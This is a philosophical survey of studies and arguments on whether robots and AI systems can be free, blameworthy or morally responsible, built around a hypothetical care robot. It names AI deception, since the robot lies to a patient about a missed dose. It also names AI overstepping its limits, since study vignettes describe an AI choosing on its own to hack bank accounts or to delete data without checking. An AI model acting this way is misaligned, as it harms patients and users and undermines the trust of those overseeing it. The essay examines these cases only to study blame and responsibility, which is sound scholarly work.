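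Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), asked students at Georgia State University to imagine future robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In the first experiment, 324 students read about robots that learned from experience, robots with all their knowledge built in, or humans who behaved in the same ways. They rated statements from 1 to 7, including eight about free will and five about moral responsibility. The students attributed much less of both to the robots than to the humans, although the robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale. Whether the robots could learn made no difference, which gives little support to Søvik's view that a robot could become free by learning from its own experiences.

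Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences also rated them as freer and more responsible, but this doesn't show which belief came first. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) found that changing whether an agent's behaviour had deterministic causes changed people's willingness to call the agent conscious, which suggests an influence in the other direction.

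Nahmias and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 278 students, in which the story specified whether the robots were conscious. Some students read that the robots really felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions, while others read that they only appeared to. The first group attributed more free will to the robots, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .05). The two groups did not differ reliably in how much moral responsibility they attributed to the robots or how well they thought the robots could reason.

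The story's claim about consciousness seemed to affect students' answers about free will by changing how far they thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride. Once the researchers took account of these emotion ratings, the claim made no further difference. Ratings of sensations, such as hearing music, did not help to predict the answers. However, the story gave the robots sensations and emotions together or withheld both, so the evidence that emotion mattered more comes only from correlations between ratings. All the robots could behave just like humans, so the experiment did not vary reasoning and can't show that reasoning is unimportant. Nahmias and colleagues don't claim that it is.

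An earlier study by Joshua Shepherd (2015), described in the later paper, did find that consciousness affected judgments of responsibility. In it, a robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. People who read that Sal was conscious were more likely to call Sal free and morally responsible. But Shepherd told participants that the non-conscious robots did not "consciously deliberate about what to do", and the later experiment did not mention this. He also asked about a particular act rather than about robots in general. Either difference might explain why the results disagree.

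### Feeling like a rock, responsible like a chimpanzee

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults each rate 13 entities from a list of 26, which included real AI systems, animals, objects and a corporation. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But they rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as highly as a chimpanzee for moral agency, though below a corporation or an adult human.

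The score for moral agency combined answers to two questions, about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. AI systems that seemed to have more of a mind tended to score higher. But Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, scored relatively low, although it ranked highest among the AI systems for planning and self-control. Participants may have been thinking about how much damage each system could do, since a car, unlike a program that plays a board game, can kill someone.

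Ladak and colleagues report that *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of US adults believed at least one existing AI system was sentient, and 10% believed ChatGPT was.

### The same decision from a person and a program

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, compared humans and machines doing the same job. They ran two experiments, analysing answers from 200 and 194 US participants, who were younger and more liberal than the general population. Each participant read about eight defendants whose details came from real Florida court records. In the first experiment, an AI program or a human adviser recommended whether to grant bail, and in the second, an AI program or a human judge decided. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

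Participants placed similarly little blame on the program and the human, and they agreed least with the statements about blame and compensation. They gave humans more responsibility for the task itself, including the authority and skill to carry it out. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or judge, human or program, should justify its advice or decision. Expecting a program to justify its output treats it a little like an agent with reasons, although some participants may only have wanted to check how it reached its answer.

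In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies, with 628 participants in total, using cases from driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that didn't, and this difference was similar for humans and machines. But some other experiments have found less blame for machines than for humans, and others have found more. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a 2024 study of people in the US, Japan and Germany, reviews these findings and concludes that the results seem to depend strongly on context.

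### AI agents that hack banks

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied which parts of the context affect people's judgments. Participants in the UK and US read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI chooses hacking by itself. The first 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

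Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the instruction specified and, in another experiment, swapped the roles of human and AI. Between 54 and 82 people judged each version in the table.

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Blame for the one who instructs | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | Make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructs human | Make money by hacking banks | 57 | 87 |
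| Human instructs AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs human | Make money | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the means itself. In a further version, it also chose the goal, because it wanted more influence over society, but its average blame was still only 73. So these participants don't seem to have required an AI to set its own ultimate goals before blaming it.

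The first two rows suggest that something like freedom matters. A human who followed the instruction to hack was rated 87 for blame, while an AI that did the same was rated 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest the ratings differ because people think a human could have refused. That is plausible, but they didn't ask participants whether the AI was free or could have refused, and participants may simply expect more of humans. In the first experiment, 20% of the explanations mentioned autonomy, and 26% mentioned intention or foresight.

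Blame also depended on how the story described the AI. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided it into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A company that described the care robot as several interacting programs might similarly shift blame away from the nursing home.

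An earlier study, *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, used a medical setting closer to the care robot's and asked 298 people about AI and human therapists. Carro and Lagnado report that judgements of cause and blame were relatively similar for the two.

### Jurors who have to divide the fault

When people rate each party's blame on a separate scale, they can blame an AI heavily without excusing anyone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 199 US participants, acting as mock jurors, to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The participants learned to look for a lack of care, a causal link and a foreseeable harm. Each then judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss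 of business data.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one. They did so more often when the company had helped cause the harm. The rate was about 40% for judgements on the leaked manuscript and about 10% for those on the weight-loss plan. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

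Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI assigned it hardly any more of the fault. The AI's share of fault correlated at 0.12 with its perceived capacity for planning and self-control, and at 0.11 with its perceived capacity for pain and pleasure. The true correlation could be zero in either case. However, the jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. They now made very different choices:

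- One moved all of the AI's share to the company, which then had 55%.
- One divided it roughly in proportion to the existing shares, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.
- One *reduced* the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share of the blame rose noticeably. In 26 of the 95 judgements where the comparison was possible, it rose by more than a proportional division would explain. A jury that could not blame the care robot might therefore blame the patient more for not checking her tablet tray.

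These results count against the idea that people blame an AI only as a way of blaming its maker. If they did, we would expect most jurors to have transferred the AI's whole share to the company.

### Blame without freedom?

Lima, Ladak, Carro, Nguyen and their colleagues did not measure how much free will people attribute to machines. The claim that people blame machines they regard as unfree therefore depends on comparing studies with different participants and questions. A 2023 driving study, *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023), offers some indirect support. It reports that participants tended to hold AI assistants responsible but still saw them mainly as tools.

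Nahmias and colleagues asked about both free will and responsibility. Students attributed more free will to conscious robots, but consciousness had no clear effect on how responsible they judged the robots to be. The first result only just reached the threshold for statistical significance and the second missed it, so the results do not show that consciousness affected the two judgments differently. In the first experiment, the students' ratings of the robots' free will were near the middle of the scale, so they did not flatly deny that the robots had it.

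If people blame machines they regard as unfree, they may be using a weaker sense of blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) defines blame as ascribing responsibility for a transgression, which does not require thinking that the AI deserves to suffer. In the bail experiments, participants' answers about blame correlated closely with their answers about who caused the outcome. The mock jurors were dividing legal fault, which differs from basic desert.

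People might instead treat the machine *as if* it were an agent, much as chess players say that a computer wants their queen. Joo found that people who saw a more humanlike mind in an AI blamed it more and blamed the humans involved less. That finding fits this reading, but the very weak correlations among the mock jurors do not. Joo also suggests that AI systems are convenient targets because blaming them carries no risk of punishing an innocent person.

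Or people may not think blame requires freedom, at least in any demanding sense. The bank experiments fit this reading if participants thought the AI could be blamed just because it had chosen the means. But the experiments also fit the view that choosing the means is a kind of freedom, a view a compatibilist might accept.

The weaker sense of blame seems to explain most of these results, especially those on legal fault. Researchers could test this by asking the same people whether the care robot lied freely, whether it is to blame, and whether it would deserve punishment even if punishing it did no good. Someone who blamed the robot but denied that it deserved such punishment would probably be using the weaker sense. Someone who thought it deserved such punishment but denied that it lied freely would seem not to think blame requires freedom.

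### Misreading determinism

Asking people directly about freedom is difficult because they may not understand determinism as philosophers do. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) describes studies that ask people about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything. The overwhelming majority say that nobody there could be morally responsible, which looks like incompatibilism, but people also say that human actions in that universe would not depend on anyone's beliefs and values.

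Most philosophers think this second answer is a mistake. In a deterministic world, the nurse's belief that the patient has had her tablet can still cause the nurse not to bring one. People who deny this may be imagining that events force the nurse to act as she does regardless of what she believes, and a compatibilist would agree that someone in that position is not free. So their answers might show only that they confuse being determined with being forced.

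Knobe replies that people have understood the story and hold an extreme view of determinism. The philosopher Sam Murray disagrees in the comments, citing a study in which many participants gave inconsistent answers. They said a person would act a certain way no matter what, but also that there was a slight chance of a different choice with everything exactly the same. Murray concludes that most people have no concept of determinism, while Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

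Misunderstanding can also make people look like compatibilists. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues argue in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020) that people often read some indeterminism into stories about determined agents. If so, calling those agents free does not show that people think freedom is compatible with determinism. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves found in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* (2020) that answers leaned towards incompatibilism once participants had to distinguish a conditional ability to do otherwise from an unconditional one.

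People don't seem to make the same mistake about computers. Knobe reports that they think a computer's output in the determined universe would depend on its data and code. They may therefore think that determinism would disrupt the nurse's choices but leave the care robot working normally, so researchers can't assume that people's answers about determined humans also apply to robots. People may still think the robot isn't free, since they may believe it never had the kind of agency that determinism could take away.

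Surveys can show what people require before they call something free, and they may help predict what juries will do. They can also show that a philosopher is wrong to claim that everyone shares an intuition, but they cannot show that the ordinary idea of freedom is the right one. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless relies on the results of Nahmias and colleagues in its case against List. List could answer that he is describing what free will is, and that people may be wrong about it. The results also give little support to the paper's claim that a system unable to feel guilt or pride cannot be meaningfully responsible, because telling students that the robots were conscious did not reliably make them hold the robots more responsible. Nahmias and colleagues argue more modestly that anyone who denies a link between consciousness and free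 will should explain why so many people believe there is one.

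## From freedom to responsibility and moral status

Suppose a care robot meets the compatibilist conditions for freedom. It recognises moral reasons and usually acts on them, and it can revise the values its makers gave it. It then lies to a patient about a missed dose. Compatibilists could agree that it lied freely and still disagree about whether it was responsible. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, for example, sets out a compatibilist account of responsibility that applies only to humans. The disagreement is partly about what responsibility requires besides freedom and partly about what the word "responsibility" means.

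### Three kinds of responsibility

Many philosophers follow Gary Watson and David Shoemaker in separating attributability, answerability and accountability. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* explains that an act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the agent's self. An agent is answerable for an act if others can properly ask it to explain and justify what it did, and accountable if they can properly blame or punish it. According to *Owning Decisions*, Watson thought that people are accountable only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it, because blaming them would otherwise be unfair.

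Writers on machines do not always mean the same kind of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that Robert Sparrow asks whether AI systems can deserve punishment, while Maximilian Kiener is concerned with the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct.

Attributability seems to require the least freedom. If a nurse lies because she cares more about her reputation than her patients, the lie shows what she is like, whether or not she could have acted otherwise. The new robot's lie would likewise be attributable to it if the lie came from the robot's own values. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they cannot critically revise. The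 comparison fits the original care robot, which has a fixed scoring rule, better than a robot that can change its values.

Answerability also requires the ability to respond to reasons, since it makes little sense to demand a justification from something that no reason could have influenced. *Should Care Robots Answer?* adds two requirements, sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards. A robot that made up a plausible excuse after every lie would not meet them. But a sincere answer doesn't require categorical freedom, because someone can give good reasons for a decision even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that they would make it.

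How much freedom accountability requires depends on what the blame is for.

| Kind of responsibility | Question about the robot's lie | Freedom it plausibly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Does the lie show what the robot values? | Acting on values of its own |
| Answerability | Can we ask the robot to justify the lie? | Reasons-responsiveness |
| Accountability, with forward-looking blame | Would blaming the robot do any good? | An ability to understand blame and change |
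| Accountability, with basic desert | Does the robot deserve blame simply for lying? | Reasons-responsiveness for compatibilists, categorical freedom for incompatibilists |

A machine might be responsible in only some of these ways. The new robot, for instance, might be answerable for its lie without deserving any blame. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) uses such accounts to argue that people could hold AI systems responsible.

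### Deserved blame and useful blame

*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes merit-based responsibility, which depends on desert, from consequence-based responsibility, which depends on whether blame is likely to have the desired effect on the agent.

The case for requiring categorical freedom is strongest for basic desert. If the nurse deserves blame in this sense, it is fitting for her to suffer the blame even if nobody benefits. That seems unfair if events before her birth guaranteed her lie. Compatibilists such as Fischer think control by reasons is enough, but they have to explain why she should suffer blame that other people escape only because their pasts were different.

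The case is weaker for forward-looking blame. Pereboom rejects basic desert but still thinks people may protest against wrongdoing to protect others, improve the wrongdoer or repair a relationship. Vargas justifies praise and blame in general by how they help people recognise moral considerations and act on them. Blaming the nurse can serve these aims even if she could not have told the truth with the past exactly as it was, as long as she understands the criticism and is able to change.

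Blaming a machine is less certain to serve them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if the purpose of responsibility is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count as moral agents. Punishing one person may deter others, but a robot may have nothing like fear and no sense of sharing an identity with a robot that has disappeared. The company could use a software update to make its other robots learn from the lie, without anyone having to blame the robot that lied.

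Social usefulness can't be the only condition for holding an agent responsible either. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should hold infants responsible too if social value were enough. A forward-looking account therefore also needs some requirement about the agent, such as an ability to understand why people are blaming it.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings people have towards one another. According to *Who is responsible?* (2025), his main aim in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) was to reconcile compatibilists and incompatibilists. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and indignation *reactive attitudes*, which are reactions to the good or ill will that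 people show.

People drop their resentment if they learn of an excuse, for example that the nurse had misread the chart. They also drop it if the other person is incapable of ordinary relationships, as a very young child is. They then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, treating the person as someone to manage, train or cure. He argued that determinism gives us no reason to take this attitude towards everyone, because it does not imply that everyone has an excuse or is incapable of ordinary relationships. He also doubted that people could give up the reactive attitudes even if a theory told them to.

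An incompatibilist can reply that resentment may be unfair even if we cannot stop feeling it. Tigard describes a continuing dispute over whether responsibility is a set of facts about an agent or depends on how other people react. *Who is responsible?* reports a criticism by the philosopher Kate Manne, who thinks that reactive attitudes often reflect differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in their place instead of tracking moral judgements. If resentment of other people can be mistaken, resentment of robots certainly can be too, which is one reason not to rely entirely on reactions when deciding whether a robot is responsible.

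Strawson's ideas have led to opposite conclusions about machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a recent argument, drawing on Strawson and Hannah Arendt, that language models cannot be accountable because they lack moral agency. Dane Leigh Gogoshin uses Strawson to argue that some robots could be responsible.

### Robots that follow the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, accepts that a responsible agent is a fitting target of people's practices of praise and blame, and looks at how those practices work. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise was wrong before the friend resented it, and the man already knew that. But the resentment stings, which gives him another reason to keep his promises in future. Gogoshin concludes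 that blame directly changes only behaviour. For it to work, people have to be sensitive to approval and disapproval, but they needn't be sensitive to moral reasons.

People also can't see one another's motives. They praise someone for being helpful without checking whether that person only wanted to impress bystanders. Gogoshin therefore argues that what makes people responsible in practice is the ability to behave reliably as moral norms require, which a robot could have. The robot would not have to feel hurt by disapproval, because its design could make it follow the norms. Gogoshin doesn't think such a robot would have moral autonomy, which involves acting directly on moral reasons, but thinks many responsible people lack it too.

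This is a plausible account of how blame changes behaviour, but it is less convincing about what makes blame appropriate. We would stop resenting the nurse if we learned that she had misread the chart, even though she said the same words to the patient. We care about her motives although we can only infer them, just as a doctor looks for an infection although it usually has to be inferred from symptoms.

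Gogoshin's standard also implies, oddly, that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that responsibility requires. A nurse who lied to all her patients would not be responsible for any of the lies, while an honest nurse would be responsible for a single lapse. The original care robot would not be responsible either if it admitted the missed dose in only 3 of 20 situations, as in the earlier example.

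One way to tell responsibility from regulation is to blame the machine for something it didn't do. Suppose a nurse angrily accuses the robot of hiding a missed dose that it had in fact reported. If the robot only reacts to disapproval, the accusation will change its behaviour just as a deserved one would, and might even make it report fewer missed doses. People who blamed such a robot would be taking the objective attitude towards it, even if they used the language of blame. A robot that understood blame would point out the mistake. But a language model could easily learn to protest at every accusation, so engineers would also have to check that the robot accepted the true ones.

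Gogoshin concedes that blaming robots could create a "blame vacuum", since they can't feel guilt and nobody can forgive them. Gogoshin suggests that institutions take responsibility when a wrongdoer cannot, whether the wrongdoer is a person or a robot. The nursing home could apologise to the patient and compensate her. This would help her, but the home would be making amends, not the robot.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

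In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that a responsible agent must be something people can punish. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient by the philosopher Zac Cogley, quotes Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned everyone that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer did not choose this one, so only the aircraft is left to hold responsible. Sparrow thinks we could punish it only if its suffering would move us morally, so that we would feel we had done something seriously wrong if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent. But the point of using robots in war was to avoid risking beings that matter in this way.

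A nursing home would face a similar problem. Switching off the new robot punishes it only if it can suffer, and if it can, the home has to ask whether it may own the robot and require it to work.

Cogley replies that we could have good reasons to punish machines that feel nothing. A robot that works among people has to learn from their criticism. It could do this through "machine guilt", a state that represents what it did wrong and how serious it was, and that changes how it evaluates similar actions in future. One function of blame is to tell wrongdoers that they acted wrongly, so that they acknowledge it. Cogley therefore thinks a robot that could acknowledge its fault would deserve blame. People could also disable or destroy the robot to express their condemnation. If punishment must by definition cause harm, this is not quite punishment, so he calls it "punishment*".

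He then asks why we want punishment to hurt. If the pain is only a means of making people feel guilty and improve, a robot that improves without pain is preferable. If we simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers, that is a fault in us and no objection to the robot. But people who believe in basic desert could answer that a wrongdoer's suffering is fitting in itself, which is different from wanting to enjoy it. Punishment* does not provide that suffering. Cogley makes a better case for forward-looking punishment, but he admits that engineers could build the robot to improve as soon as someone told it about its mistake, and then nobody would need to punish it.

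Sparrow (2021) later objected more broadly, in *Why machines cannot be moral*, that trying to build ethics into machines rests on a misunderstanding of what ethics is.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) connects feeling to understanding as well as to punishment. Véliz thinks a moral zombie could not be a moral agent, because it feels nothing and nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. An agent would not need to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz also agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and thinks a machine's "values" would only be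 items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights.

The argument is strongest for acts that are wrong because they hurt someone. The lie to the patient was wrong partly because it hurt her, but also because she was entitled to the truth about her treatment, even if it upset her. A machine might be able to grasp this without having felt pain. Its values would also determine what it did. Véliz could answer that nothing would matter to the machine. The disagreement is then about whether caring about something requires feeling or only the right kind of influence on one's choices, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

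Véliz leaves free will aside, so the argument would apply even to a machine with categorical freedom. But Véliz also writes that we feel no moral outrage at algorithms because they "could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input". In a deterministic world, the same is true of the nurse, given her brain and circumstances. A compatibilist who agrees with Véliz about feeling should therefore drop this remark.

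Véliz's practical worry is that the people who make and use algorithms will escape blame if it goes to the algorithms. Punishing a robot would be "mere staging". This worry, like the one about calling machines free, is a reason for caution, not evidence about what machines are. Refusing to blame a machine also doesn't always shift the blame to its makers. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors blamed the victim more instead.

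### Whose intentions?

Deborah Johnson denies that artefacts have intentions of their own. According to Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, she finds three sets of intentions in any computer system at work: the designer's, the user's and the system's. The system's intentions come entirely from the designer's and the user's. A search engine works without its designer present, but it does what the designer built it to do with whatever the user types. Johnson therefore calls artefacts moral entities but not moral agents. She and Keith Miller compare a traffic light to an officer directing traffic, who performs the same function but is not morally the same.

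A traffic light is too simple an example to settle the matter for a robot that can revise its values. It can also be hard to say whose intentions a large program contains. Behdadi and Munthe quote Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's reply that teams write most software, managers influence it, and some of its ready-made components have uncertain origins. Perhaps nobody at the company intended the robot to lie about missed doses. One team may have written a rule for keeping patients calm and another a rule for reporting errors, and the lie may have come from how the rules interacted. We can still blame the company for negligence because it should have tested for this, but that doesn't show that anyone intended the lie.

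Tollon objects that Johnson, by assuming a libertarian view of human freedom, needlessly brings an unresolved dispute about free will into the debate about machines. Autonomy could instead mean acting according to one's aims, or acting without coercion or manipulation. The new robot might be autonomous in these senses. Without her libertarian assumption, Johnson has to rely mainly on the argument from design, which is weaker against a machine that can reject what its designers gave it.

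### Setting freedom aside

Floridi and Sanders, who separate moral agency from responsibility, count a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and can adapt its behavior in response to those interactions. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly how much detail an observer considers. An engineer who reads a robot's whole program may see only fixed rules, while a nurse who works with the robot sees it learning from its mistakes.

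Floridi and Sanders call such a system "accountable" for the good or evil it causes, but unlike Watson, they do not use the word to mean that it can deserve blame. The advantage they see in this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can deal directly with a machine that behaves badly without insisting on finding a human culprit. Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who should repair the machine and make amends. Véliz objects that we cannot identify something as a moral agent without also judging it responsible for what it does.

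Floridi and Sanders are right that a nursing home should correct a dangerous robot even if philosophers still disagree about free will. But under their proposal, the robot's lie can be wrong even if no one is to blame for it. Behdadi and Munthe point out that the proposal's definitions alone also rule out the view that moral agents who do wrong can deserve blame.

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people *should* include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, rather than whether machines are moral agents. A nursing home might ask whether a robot should sign the medication record in its own name, explain its mistakes to families or take part in an inquiry. The answers could differ, since a robot's explanation may be useful even if letting it take the blame would only protect the managers. Behdadi and Munthe suggest gradually giving more responsibility to a machine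 that learns and develops, somewhat as adults do with a growing child.

Behdadi and Munthe admit that any rule about whom to include raises a "demarcation problem". A rule that excludes robots from blame because they can't feel guilt may also exclude some people whom we want to hold responsible, and relaxing it to include all of those people may let in some robots. They would rather treat too many things as moral agents than too few. But wrongly blaming a robot also harms people, because a family that accepts the robot as the culprit may stop questioning the company.

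Their question is more useful to a nursing home than the traditional one, but it still involves freedom. Anyone who believes in basic desert will say that we should blame the robot only if it deserves blame, which depends on whether it was free. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that setting desert aside would itself require an ethical argument.

### What people might owe a responsible machine

If the new robot is responsible for its lie, people may owe it something in return. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon argues that people must grant moral rights to robots that become full ethical agents. The term comes from James Moor, who distinguished four types of ethical agent. Formosa and colleagues illustrate three of them with toasters. A toaster that burns someone's hand is an ethical impact agent. It is an implicit ethical agent if its designers added a light to warn people that it is hot. An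 explicit ethical agent would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Gordon's claim belongs to a long tradition. On a view often attributed to Kant, the rational agency that makes people responsible also gives them their dignity, and we have direct duties only to beings that have it. Many philosophers now think we owe something to animals, which are not moral agents, but they usually assume that every moral agent is a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such a being.

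Formosa and colleagues think that AI could provide a realistic case of a moral agent that is not a moral patient. A future machine without consciousness might weigh moral considerations well enough, across a wide enough range of new situations, to be a moral agent in a limited sense. But they suggest that a moral patient must be able to register consciously that something has promoted or frustrated its interests. They give the example of a Vulcan who feels neither pleasure nor pain but is still aware when its interests are frustrated. On this view, we could owe something to the Vulcan but not to a machine that was aware of nothing. They offer this as a possibility that needs more defence, since some philosophers think moral deliberation itself requires consciousness, and others think ecosystems can be moral patients.

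The two positions conflict only if a machine could gain rights through moral reasoning alone. If Gordon means "full ethical agents" in Moor's sense, those agents are conscious, and Formosa and colleagues could accept them as moral patients. Gogoshin does not claim that moral reasoning alone is enough, and regards responsibility as insufficient for the rights that people may have because they are sentient. Gogoshin reports that List takes a similar view and thinks the artificial agents engineers can currently build lack the consciousness that full protection requires.

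Whether we owe a responsible robot anything also depends on the kind of responsibility it has. We might owe nothing to a robot that was only answerable. If a nurse falsely accused it of lying, she should correct the mistake for the sake of the patient and the patient's family, who need to know what happened. But a robot that deserved to suffer for lying would have to be capable of suffering, and it would then be wrong to make it suffer for a lie it had not told. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering, any machine that people could punish would also be a moral patient.

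Joanna Bryson thinks people should avoid the problem by not building such machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that building them may well be possible but sees no coherent reason to create artefacts that would compete with people for standing as moral agents or patients.
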